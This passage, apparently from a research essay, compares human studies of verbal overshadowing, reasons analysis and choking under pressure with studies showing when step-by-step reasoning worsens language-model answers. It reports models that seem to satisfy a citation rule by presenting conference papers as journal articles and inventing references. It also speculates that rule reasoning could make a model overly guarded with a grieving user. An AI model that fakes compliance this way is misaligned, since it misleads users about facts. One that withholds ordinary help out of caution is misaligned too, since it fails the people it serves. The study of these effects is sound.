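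This makes the insight experiments much weaker evidence that reasoning in words makes answers worse. Writing a condolence note is a verbal task, and thinking aloud, if anything, slightly helped Gilhooly and colleagues' students with verbal problems. However, those problems had correct answers, and tone may be harder to reason about than a puzzle about how many socks to take from a drawer.

### Three explanations

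Schooler and Engstler-Schooler originally proposed that the content of a description interferes with the memory. For example, a witness who writes that the robber had a thin nose, when it was average, might later look for a thin nose and pass over the right man. In support of this, Meissner, Brigham and Kelley found the strongest impairment in their study when they made people fill 25 lines with description, guessing if necessary. The original memory seems to survive, though. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino point to one of the 1990 experiments, in which giving people less time to choose reduced the harm, as if they reached the visual memory first and the verbal one afterwards.

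But misleading content can't be the whole explanation, because describing one thing can impair memory for another. In an experiment by Dodson and colleagues, people who had seen a man's face and a woman's face became worse at recognising both after describing only one. Westerman and Larsen found that describing a car impaired memory for a face. Many studies also found no correlation between how well people described a face and how well they recognised it. Schooler therefore argued in *Verbalization produces a transfer inappropriate processing shift* (2002) that the impairment occurs because describing something changes how people process whatever comes next.

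People recognise a face largely by how it looks as a whole, but what they can describe is mostly its separate features. If describing a face leaves them attending to features, they will be worse at recognising any face for a while. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without any description. After the robbery video, they showed people large letters made up of smaller ones. People who named the large letters later identified the robber more often than a control group, and people who named the small letters did so less often. A temporary shift in attention would also explain why delays, music and mazes can remove the effect. But Chin and Schooler acknowledged that hardly anyone had measured the shift directly, for instance by testing whether people notice small letters more after describing a face.

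Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004 that describing makes people more cautious. Someone who has just struggled to describe a face may doubt their memory and answer that the robber isn't there, even when he is in the line-up. The same caution should help when he is absent, and describers did do better than controls when Clare and Lewandowsky left him out. The effect disappeared when people had to choose someone, but other researchers have found an effect even with forced choices. Caution is also a poor explanation for the wine results, because a drinker who became equally doubtful about all four wines would have kept the same score.

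The replication shows that caution was probably part of the story. These are the pooled answers from the 22 laboratories in which people described the robber just before the line-up, found by adding up the counts and percentages that Alogna and colleagues published:

| | Picked the robber | Picked someone else | Answered "not present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the robber | 38% | 25% | 37% |
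| Listed capitals | 54% | 25% | 21% |

People made fewer correct identifications and answered "not present" more often instead, while the share of wrong picks didn't fall. Greater caution could explain the extra "not present" answers, but on its own it should also have reduced wrong picks. A mixture of greater caution and poorer recognition would fit these figures better, because the extra wrong picks from poorer recognition could offset the reduction from caution. Alogna and colleagues left the question open because the robber was in every line-up, and separating the explanations would also require line-ups without him.

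The effect of timing doesn't decide between the explanations either. A temporary shift in processing should do most harm when the line-up immediately follows the description. But interference from the description's content could produce the same pattern if people describe a face less accurately after waiting 20 minutes. Chin and Schooler expected different mechanisms to operate in different situations, which seems the most reasonable reading of the mixed evidence.

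### From a robber's face to a written reply

All these tasks had a correct answer, and the experimenters counted identifications and solutions. Nobody judged the overall quality of a piece of work, so the results don't measure how much worse a reply would seem to its reader. The nearest equivalent in a model would be a failure to recognise something, and researchers have tested models on faces too. Experiments in which people list reasons for a preference come closer to measuring quality.

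The witnesses also had to work from memory, whereas a model still has the grieving user's message in its input while it writes. That should reduce any interference from a bad description. But a chain of thought leads directly into the answer, and in people that order did more harm.

The participants were also describing what they had seen or tasted, not working out what a rule required. Of the four conditions set out earlier, theirs was closer to reasoning without a specification (B) than to reasoning with one (D). So verbal overshadowing is at best a reason to expect that reasoning makes outputs somewhat worse (A − B). Whether adding a specification would worsen them further depends on which explanation of verbal overshadowing is right.

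If the harm comes from inaccurate descriptions, reasoning about a rule should be safe as long as the model doesn't misdescribe the user's message. The harm would be more worrying if it came from a shift in processing, because describing a car was enough to impair memory for a face. Checking a draft rule by rule might similarly lead a model to attend to the parts of its reply rather than the whole, although it's unclear whether models have anything like these two ways of processing.

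Caution may be the easiest of the three to imagine in a model. After reasoning about what could go wrong, a model might recognise that the user wants to talk about their father but still recommend a counsellor because that seems safer. An experimenter could test for this by asking the model what the user wants, with and without reasoning about the rules. If its answers were equally good but its replies to the user became more guarded, the rules would have made it less willing to act on what it understood without affecting its understanding.

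## Human experiments on giving reasons and on attending to technique

A preference, such as which picture to hang on a wall, can't be right or wrong in the way a witness's choice at a line-up can. To study preferences, psychologists often use reasons analysis, a task in which people list their reasons for liking or disliking something before they rate it or choose. A model does something fairly similar when it reasons about two possible replies before choosing one.

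### Jams, courses and posters

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 college students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others gave reasons for choosing their university major. According to JoVE, a journal that publishes filmed experiments, seven trained tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45.

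Students' ratings of jams correlated 0.55 with the experts' ranking when they gave no reasons for their taste, but only 0.11 when they did. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports these figures. It is an extract from a book by the psychologists Newell and Shanks, who doubt the usual interpretation of the study. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they were explaining tastes that had blended together in memory. Five early participants wrote their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to be conclusive. Newell and Shanks also suspect that students made their ratings match their reasons because they expected someone to check.

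In Wilson and Schooler's other study, 243 students chose college courses. Some first analysed their reasons, and others first evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, other students' ratings of the courses) than a control group's did. According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, whereas evaluating everything made students' judgements more moderate, so that they distinguished less between good courses and bad ones. Evaluating every attribute is the closest thing in these experiments to scoring drafts against a rubric, and the explanation suggests that such scoring could do harm even when every criterion is sensible. A model that gives both a warm reply and a cold one credit on a dozen points may end up rating them about the same.

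Agreement with experts is an odd standard for taste, as Wilson accepted. Someone who prefers the jam that experts ranked 44th loses nothing by eating it. So Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let people choose something to keep and later asked how much they liked it (*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*).

Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others answered questions about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and was unexpectedly allowed to choose one to take home. About 25 days later, a different experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it,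 and what they would sell it for.

| | Gave no reasons | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Took home an art poster | 95% (20 of 21) | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Later satisfaction, everyone | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, those who took an art poster | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Later satisfaction, little education in art | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more education in art | 0.14 | −0.02 |

(Satisfaction is on a standardised scale on which 0 is about average for the participants.)

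Newell and Shanks's objections to the jam study are much weaker against the poster study. The women could see the posters as they wrote their reasons, so they didn't have to rely on memory. They also had little reason to worry about how they looked to the experimenter, because the experimenter threw away their written reasons before they rated the posters, they put their ratings in a closed box, and they were alone when they picked their posters from rolled-up copies.

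### Weighting what one can say

Wilson and colleagues think that people ordinarily weigh a thing's qualities well enough to choose something they'll like, without knowing how much weight they give each one. When asked for reasons, they come up with whatever is easy to put into words and sounds plausible. Someone who likes a Monet may think only of its slightly unpleasant colours and its dull subject, a haystack, and decide they don't like it much. After they take a different poster home, they stop analysing it and their usual taste returns. A model might similarly give too much weight to qualities that are easy to name, and so prefer a thorough, cold draft.

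The women's written reasons fit this account. The women gave an average of 1.95 reasons for liking the humorous posters, which hardly anyone in the control group wanted, and 0.92 for disliking them. For the art posters, the figures were 1.59 and 1.20. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons correlated 0.93 with her ratings. But nobody had measured what the women thought before they wrote, so we can't tell from the correlation how far the reasons changed their opinions and how far they expressed opinions the women already had.

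One row in the table doesn't fit the explanation well. Women who gave reasons and took an art poster were less satisfied than women who took one without giving reasons, though Wilson and colleagues point out that they should have had nothing to regret. Some of them may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, or writing reasons may make people less satisfied with a choice in some way unrelated to weights. The difference may also be chance, since only 14 women gave reasons and took an art poster.

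Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) repeated the course study with a modified procedure in *Thinking too much or too little*. Students who reflected on how they were deciding distinguished less between important and unimportant information, and said they hadn't weighted it as they should. They also processed less of the information about the courses. This suggests that reflection did harm partly by using up effort that students would otherwise have spent on the courses. If so, a model could remedy this by reasoning more about the grieving user, and wouldn't need to reason less overall.

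Wilson and colleagues would expect no harm from analysing reasons for liking something like a can opener, which has few plausible attractions, because the reasons people give are probably the real ones. Many rules in a specification are similarly simple, such as whether a reply is in the right language or includes a required warning, and a model can presumably reason about those without making its output worse. Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who concentrated on their feelings, without trying to explain them, didn't change their attitudes the way people who analysed their reasons did. When people analysed their reasons on four separate occasions, their attitudes changed about as much as when they did it once.

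When they chose, the women who gave reasons rated their posters as highly as the control group rated theirs. The difference appeared only weeks later. If reasoning about rules affected a model in a similar way, we couldn't discover it by asking the model, straight after its reasoning, whether it had picked the better draft, because it would probably weigh the drafts' qualities in the same skewed way again.

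### Choosing without deliberating

Ap Dijksterhuis, a Dutch social psychologist, went further than Wilson and argued that people make better complex choices when they stop thinking about them. *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006) proposed that conscious thought is precise and can follow strict rules, such as a maximum price, but can't hold much information at once. Unconscious thought, which supposedly continues while attention is elsewhere, can't follow strict rules but can combine many details into an overall judgement. If this were true, it would be the best human parallel to the complaint about language models, because deliberation would make people better at following rules but worse at judging the whole.

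In their main experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, each with either four or twelve good or bad attributes. The best car had 75% good attributes, two had 50% and the worst had 25%. People then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams, and chose a car. With four attributes per car, those who had thought about the cars generally chose well. Newell and Shanks report that with twelve, only 25% of those who had thought about the cars picked the best one, no better than guessing, compared with 60% of those who had solved anagrams.

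Each condition had only 18 to 22 people. A second experiment, which measured attitudes to the cars, had 12 to 14 per condition. Two further studies asked shoppers how much they had thought about a purchase and how satisfied they were with it. Among 27 customers leaving IKEA, those who had thought more were less satisfied a few weeks later, whereas among 27 leaving a department store that sold simpler goods, they were more satisfied. But the shoppers had decided for themselves how long to think, and someone who can't find a sofa they like may think for longer and also end up with one they don't like. The p values for the paper's key results all fall just below 0.04, 0.03 or 0.02. A p value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05. Real effects tend to produce a wider spread of p values, so this cluster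 is a warning sign.

Other laboratories got mixed results. Supporters of the theory answered that the effect appears only under certain conditions, which include the kind of puzzle people do while distracted. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, tried to meet those conditions and still didn't find the effect, but their experiments were small. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) then ran one large enough to give a clear answer.

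Nieuwenstein and colleagues analysed choices from 399 psychology students. Each student chose once among four cars and once among four apartments, making one choice after deliberating and the other after three minutes of a word-search puzzle. Each option had twelve properties, shown on a screen one at a time for two and a half seconds each. Students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict a result. The data were 7.83 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size supporters expected from their own experiments.

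They then pooled 61 results from experiments of this type. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four deliberation and 45 neither. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant advantages came from the smaller, less precise studies. As with verbal overshadowing, this suggests that null results went unpublished. After a standard correction for such missing studies, the advantage fell to 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) found no significant benefit of distraction for clinicians either. Citations of the theory have nevertheless continued to rise, according to Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022).

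This theory is no longer good grounds for arguing that models write better without thinking. The replication also provides a little evidence against the idea that overthinking does harm. Half of the students could stop deliberating whenever they liked, and took 23 seconds on average. The rest had to deliberate for the full three minutes. Those who had to continue chose the best option 59.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the others, so the extra time apparently neither hurt nor helped.

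These experiments have a further flaw as a test of holistic judgement. The experimenters scored choices against an unweighted checklist, so the "best" car was the one with the most good attributes, and a cupholder could count for as much as fuel economy. Newell and Shanks and other researchers used a fairer measure, asking people how much each attribute mattered to them. Most people had chosen the car that suited their own priorities, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once, which is reassuring for deliberation.

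The evidence from the jam and poster studies is stronger than the evidence for this theory but weaker than that for verbal overshadowing. The studies were about as small as Dijksterhuis's experiments, and the main poster results, with p values of 0.02 and just under 0.05, are no more secure than his. Dijksterhuis and van Olden also found that people who contemplated posters at length were less satisfied than people who looked briefly, but that study comes from the laboratory whose other findings failed to replicate. Tordesillas and Chaiken's experiment partly supports the course study. No large preregistered replication of the jam or poster experiment seems to have appeared. It is reasonable to believe that giving reasons can change what people choose, since Wilson's group found this several times. There is much less evidence that it makes their choices worse, and the gap between 0.55 and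 0.11 is probably not a reliable measure of any harm.

### Attending to technique

People who play sports are more familiar with the worry that thinking too hard while doing something makes them do it worse. Psychologists have often tested this with golf putting, because beginners can learn to putt in a laboratory and the experimenter can count the balls that go in.

Masters (1992), in *Knowledge, Knerves and Know-how*, taught beginners to putt in two ways. One group received explicit instructions on technique. The other received none, and had to call out random letters while practising so that they couldn't easily work out rules of their own. Masters then put both groups under pressure, with money at stake and someone evaluating their putting. The players who had learned without rules kept improving, while those who had learned with rules did not. Masters argued that anxious players use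 the rules they know to consciously control a movement they normally make without them, which he came to call reinvestment, and that players who know few rules have little to use in this way.

*On the Fragility of Skilled Performance* (Beilock and Carr, 2001) found that experienced golfers could say more than novices about how to putt in general, but remembered less about the individual putts they had just made. This suggests that they hadn't been attending to each step. Beilock and Carr then trained beginners until they were fairly fluent and put them under pressure. Those who had practised normally or with a distracting second task got worse, but those who had practised in front of a camera, which made them self-conscious about their movements from the start, did not. Pressure early in training, when players still needed to attend to each step, helped them.

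They also trained people in alphabet arithmetic, such as deciding whether A + 2 = C, and this skill didn't suffer under pressure. People work out these answers in steps that they hold in mind, so paying closer attention to the steps doesn't change the method. But in putting, practice has joined the steps into a single movement, and attention breaks it up again. Researchers call this account explicit monitoring.

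In both of these studies, pressure was meant to make people attend to technique, but the researchers couldn't directly observe whether it did. Flegal and Anderson (2008), in *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance*, explicitly asked golfers to think about their technique. The golfers practised a putt until they could make it reliably. They then spent five minutes either describing in detail what they had been doing or doing an unrelated verbal task, before trying to reach the same standard again. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed about twice as many attempts as those who hadn't. The less skilled golfers showed no such harm. Even the better players were of intermediate standard, so the experiment doesn't contradict Montero's view that true experts can think as they perform.

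*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* offers a way to connect the golf and poster findings. Deliberation makes people less likely to give their dominant response, the one that comes most readily. On this view, whether deliberation does harm depends mostly on how good that response was. People lose by deliberating when it was good, as with a skilled putt or an immediate liking for a picture, and should gain when it was bad.

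### Golfer, beginner or something else

Expertise seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Skill at golf made people more vulnerable to the effects of putting things into words, whereas education in art appeared to protect them (though the interaction with education was not statistically significant). Both results make sense if what matters is how far a person's ability exceeds what they can say about it, as Melcher and Schooler suspected with wine. An intermediate golfer putts much better than he can explain putting. A student who has taken several art courses has learned to talk about paintings as well as look at them, so her reasons are more likely to agree with her taste.

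A language model writing a condolence note without a chain of thought seems more like the golfer than the beginner. It has learned from a huge number of examples, writes fluent sentences immediately, and doesn't need to consult a rule about how to begin. If the resemblance held, rules about tone would most harm the models that write best, as the Dreyfus brothers' account implies.

But a fluent response can still be a poor one. In the work of Gueorguieva and colleagues, the models whose replies followed one template of sympathy were answering directly, without reasoning first, so the template was their dominant response. Such a model is like a self-taught golfer whose smooth swing includes a bad habit. A coach would want him to think about the swing, even if he missed some putts while changing it. Deliberation may therefore hurt a model's replies to some kinds of request and not others, depending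 on how good its direct replies already are. An experimenter could check this by having people rate the direct replies, then testing whether reasoning about rules lowers the ratings of the good ones and raises those of the poor ones. Some of this movement would occur by chance, because replies with unusually high or low ratings tend to be closer to average next time, so the experiment would need a second set of direct replies to show how much.

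The comparison with golf also fails, mostly in ways that favour the model. A model doesn't face the time limit that keeps a golfer, like Polanyi's batsman, from exerting conscious control mid-stroke. It also computes each token the same way whether or not the preceding text contains rules, so it has no obvious equivalent of switching from automatic to conscious control. Alphabet arithmetic, where pressure did not harm performance, may be the better comparison for tasks that a model already does in written steps, but it seems a strange comparison for finding the right words for a bereaved person.

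In people, the harm from deliberation continues after the deliberation ends. Flegal and Anderson's golfers had finished describing their putting before they putted again, and the women in the poster study had finished writing their reasons before they chose. Finishing its reasoning before it starts its answer therefore doesn't make a model safe. The reasoning stays in the model's input while it writes the answer, so it has at least as good a chance of having an effect as in people.

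A model can revise a draft before it answers, which the golfers could not do with a putt. It can also keep its first reaction, which the women in the poster study recovered only after several weeks. An experimenter could have a model answer directly, then reason about the specification and write a second reply, then choose between the two. If reasoning does harm only because a good first reaction gets lost, keeping the direct reply available should remove most of the harm. If the model still chooses the reasoned reply where human readers prefer the direct one, it is weighing the two badly, and more chances to revise won't help.

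## Tasks on which step-by-step reasoning makes language models worse

If thinking in words harms people on certain tasks, it might harm models on the same ones. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this. It sorted such tasks from psychology into six types and turned one experiment of each type into a much larger test for models. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

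Research like this nearly always uses tasks with a correct answer, which are easy to score. It can show that reasoning sometimes makes answers worse, but not that it makes prose stiff.

### Six tasks from psychology

| Task | What the model had to do | Answering directly → reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden grammar | Decide whether a string of letters fits the pattern of 15 examples | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% correct |
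| Faces | Find the same person among five pictures | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% correct |
| Rule with exceptions | Learn the labels of ten vehicles from feedback | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 rounds needed |
| Contradictions | Judge whether two statements are inconsistent | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9%; Gemini 1.5 Pro: 73.2% → 68.2% |
| Tilting cups | Choose the water level at which two cups would spill at the same angle | No significant change in any model |
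| Apartments | Choose the best of four apartments | Mixed, mostly better |

Reasoning clearly hurt performance on the first three tasks. Of the eight models tested on the hidden grammar both with and without reasoning, seven did worse with it. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 percentage points, is between two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on the same problems, not much better than guessing. But GPT-4o scored only 62.5% when it reasoned, so most of the drop also occurs within a single model.

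All six models tested on the face task did worse with reasoning, although for one of them the difference could easily be due to chance. The first picture stayed in the input while the model compared the others with it, so reasoning can do harm even when the model doesn't have to remember anything. Reasoning may therefore also worsen a reply to a grieving user, even though the user's message stays in the input, but words capture a message far better than they capture a face.

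In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the right label for 80% of the vehicles, and the licence plate identified every vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it learned all ten labels in about three rounds. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight out of ten right after 15 rounds, apparently because it kept applying the general rule to the exceptions. With a prompt that firmly instructed it to match licence plates, it did as well as when it answered directly. This is the most worrying of the three results for a model with a specification, because rules for behaviour are general and many people are exceptions to them. A model that reasons about a rule against therapy speak might enforce it even with someone who finds that language comforting. However, GPT-4o had come up with the vehicle rule itself, whereas a specification can state its own exceptions.

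Liu and colleagues argue that a human limit carries over to models when it comes from language. Both people and models struggle to describe faces and irregular patterns in words, and explaining things in words favours simple rules. Other limits are specific to people. The participants in the original contradiction experiment had no training in logic, whereas models have read a lot about it. People judge tilted cups better when they imagine the movement, but models have no experience of tilting anything, so reasoning could not take that advantage away from them. Liu and colleagues also accept that their adaptations may have removed the harm from some tasks.

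On this account, reasoning should make a condolence note worse if good tone is like the hidden grammar, which a model learns from examples but can't put into words. But *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the grammar result and finds that losing such learned associations is a benefit when they are prejudices.

The losses are also unusual. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none had as large an average loss. They had looked for tasks on which reasoning hurts performance, and most tasks aren't like these.

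### Choosing among apartments

The apartment task looks most like judging a whole, because no single feature settles it. Liu and colleagues listed 80 features and wrote one good, one bad and two neutral statements about each. Each apartment received one statement per feature, so a model had to choose among four apartments on the basis of 320 statements. Some choices were closer than others:

| Correct choices, direct → reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
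|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap between best and second best | 50% → 62% | 35% → 50% | 47% → 45% | 42% → 6% |
| Medium gap | 62% → 72% | 57% → 58% | 57% → 56% | 44% → 5% |
| Large gap | 81% → 95% | 72% → 84% | 80% → 87% | 43% → 20% |

Llama did so badly because it often failed to return an answer after deliberating. The other models mostly improved, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memory, since models, unlike people, can reread every statement. A simpler explanation is that deliberation may not harm people's choices of this kind either, as Nieuwenstein and colleagues found in a large replication.

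The experiment shows that reasoning can help a model add up many considerations, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning helps with holistic judgement than it seems. GPT-4o had rated how much each statement would matter to an average tenant, from −5 to 5, and the "best" apartment was the one with the highest average rating. The right answer was therefore a sum of separate marks, like a rubric score. The models' chains of thought roughly matched this method, adding up the importance of the features one by one. To test whether reasoning also helps a model judge how the considerations fit together, an experimenter could ask people which apartment they would rather live in and score the models against their choices.

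### Following instructions to the letter

Instruction-following tests are more like reasoning about a specification, since the prompt contains rules the model has to obey. They fill cells C and D of the experiment set out earlier, but they measure whether the output satisfies the constraints.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, evaluated 15 models on two tests of following instructions. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 400 words. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions, many with requirements that depend on one another. When told to reason step by step, 13 out of 14 models met fewer requirements on IFEval, and all 14 did on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. Stronger models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%, both when prompted to reason and when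 using its own thinking mode.

Li and colleagues then read the answers that had changed. Reasoning helped with formatting and unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It made answers worse when the model focused on content and missed a simple requirement, or when it added something seemingly helpful that broke one, such as an English explanation in a reply meant to be entirely in another language. Reasoning could similarly make a condolence note worse by leading the model to add one more helpful suggestion.

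They also looked for a cause inside the models. As a model produces each token, it draws on earlier text to different degrees, and numbers called attention weights show roughly how much it draws on each earlier token. Li and colleagues averaged the weights on the words that stated the requirements while the model was writing its answer:

constraint attention = total attention to the tokens that state requirements ÷ number of those tokens

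Reasoning usually lowered this measure of attention, and lowered it more on prompts where reasoning made the output worse. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because attention weights add up to one and the chain of thought takes a share. That doesn't explain the larger drop in the failures, since the length of the reasoning had little to do with success. But lower attention may accompany a failure without causing it, and the main comparison of successes and failures comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

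Letting models review and rewrite their reasoned answers was more promising on IFEval, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 92.1% and DeepSeek-V3 88.3%, both higher than their scores when answering directly. But on ComplexBench, most models did worse after reviewing their answers than before.

Telling a model to reason changes the prompt, which could affect how well the model follows instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) avoided this by keeping the prompts the same and switching thinking mode on and off in five Qwen3 models. Thinking lowered the share of IFEval prompts on which a model met every requirement by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. But 10 to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 4.8% of prompts passed only with thinking and 5.4% passed only without it. Some prompts would probably switch after any small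 change to the input, so thinking may not have caused all of these differences.

Thinking tended to help models meet requirements that span the whole answer, such as a word count, and to hurt on requirements about exact local form, such as writing only in lower case or ending on a set phrase. Senthil Kumar sorted the requirements into these groups partly by how the Qwen3 models had done on them, so those models were bound to show the pattern. Four Hunyuan models provide an independent test, and all four showed the same split. With thinking, they gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on the whole-answer requirements and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on the local ones, even though thinking improved three of them overall and left the fourth no better or worse.

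Answer length explains much of the loss, since every extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden comma. Among pairs of Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss on local form shrank from 8.5 points to about two. Thinking about a requirement also didn't reliably lead a model to meet it. How relevant the chain of thought was to a requirement barely correlated with whether the model met it (about 0.02 for the first group and −0.05 for the second).

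If tone worked like these requirements, reasoning would improve the overall plan of a condolence note but make some of its phrasing worse. This is speculative, because a program can check for commas but not for warmth. The two studies also don't agree on every checkable rule. Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps models put an answer in quotation marks, but it consistently made the Qwen3 models worse at this.

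### Complying by distorting the facts

When a rule is hard to satisfy, a model can break it openly or appear to follow it while making something else worse. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Many of the best-known papers on those topics appeared at conferences rather than in journals, and the prompt told the models to fill in every field, so "I don't know" was not an allowed answer. Students then looked up all the references.

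| Share of 250 references | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper, falsely presented as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

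(The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other three.)

Without reasoning, the models mostly named real papers and broke the rule. With reasoning, they broke it far less often but misreported more papers. One answer described a well-known NeurIPS conference paper as an article in an IEEE journal and gave a false volume number. Both models also invented more papers when reasoning, though only Gemini's increase was statistically significant.

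This is close to the claim about specifications. The prompt states a rule, reasoning makes the model obey it, and a quality that the rule doesn't mention gets worse. A checker that tested only whether each reference had the form of a journal article would have passed the false ones. Similarly, a model told to make a condolence note personal might mention memories of the father that the user never shared.

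But most of the extra compliance didn't involve misreported or invented papers. For GPT-5.2, violations fell by 61.6 points, while misreported and invented papers together rose by 8.8. A separate score, from 0 to 2, measured whether the papers existed and had accurate details. With reasoning, it rose from 1.48 to 1.56 for GPT-5.2 and fell from 1.57 to 1.37 for Gemini, so by this measure the harm outweighed the benefit only for Gemini. The experiment also didn't test the models without the journal rule. Reasoning may make them invent references with or without such a rule, in which case the harm wouldn't come from reasoning about a rule. Niimi recommends letting models admit that they can't satisfy a constraint, which seems sensible for specifications too.

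### Reasoning for too long

A model overthinks when it reasons too much, and the usual evidence is that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sampled 50 chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for each of 30 hard competition math problems, then grouped them by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Multiplying numbers of 7 to 11 digits showed the same pattern, while much smaller numbers were always easy and much larger ones were almost always too hard. To explain the drop, the paper suggests that the model either persists with a bad approach or finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it.

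Length may be a symptom, however. A chain of thought that starts badly is likely to run long, much as Montero suspected that performers stop to think because things are already going wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how this can create an illusion of harm. Suppose four chains of thought are running and three have reached the right answer. Two of the correct ones then finish. Accuracy among those still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore split any change in accuracy into two parts:

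change in accuracy = change in the answers of chains still running + effect of other chains finishing

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, a small DeepSeek model's accuracy fell by 8.3 points, even though the chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points. The fall happened because chains with correct answers had finished early, which lowered accuracy by 16.8 points. Across six models, every fall in accuracy had this same cause.

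They also measured the harm directly by letting the small model continue four times from each of 379 points where it already had a correct answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, though at 348 of the points the model never lost the answer. Continued reasoning also repaired errors. When they planted a false correction in the reasoning, the model was right 32.2% of the time if it answered immediately and 93.6% of the time if it kept thinking.

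*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a less reassuring estimate. Guan and colleagues cut chains of thought from six open models at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy had first peaked, and accuracy with the full chain was 9.03 points below the peak. Part of that gap is probably chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy stayed at 50% throughout, the best of 30 measurements of 16 answers each would still be about 75%. On MATH-500, a set of problems that Zhou and colleagues also used, the gap was only 1.83 points. The large gaps were on science questions and programming, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

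In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of real harm, because in some experiments they set how much the models should reason. They asked trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant detail, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. On a version with irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. None of the models showed this kind of decline on standard arithmetic tests.

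In another of their tasks, models had to predict students' grades from details of the students' lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which are plausible influences but predicted little. This shift is consistent with the idea that reasoning gives more weight to whatever sounds plausible. Giving the model examples of real students and their grades largely corrected it. If the same holds for tone, that is a further reason to put examples of good replies in a specification.

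Newer models still show some of these problems. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when the prompt contained distractors, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark and model it tested. It compared reasoning at the lengths the models naturally produced, so it can't show whether longer reasoning caused the lower accuracy. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking on tasks about individual characters when the prompt contained one example. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models without thinking scored 58.4% on LogiQA2, a logic test that rewards recognising patterns, while thinking models scored 54.1%. Thinking models scored higher on four of the paper's six benchmarks.

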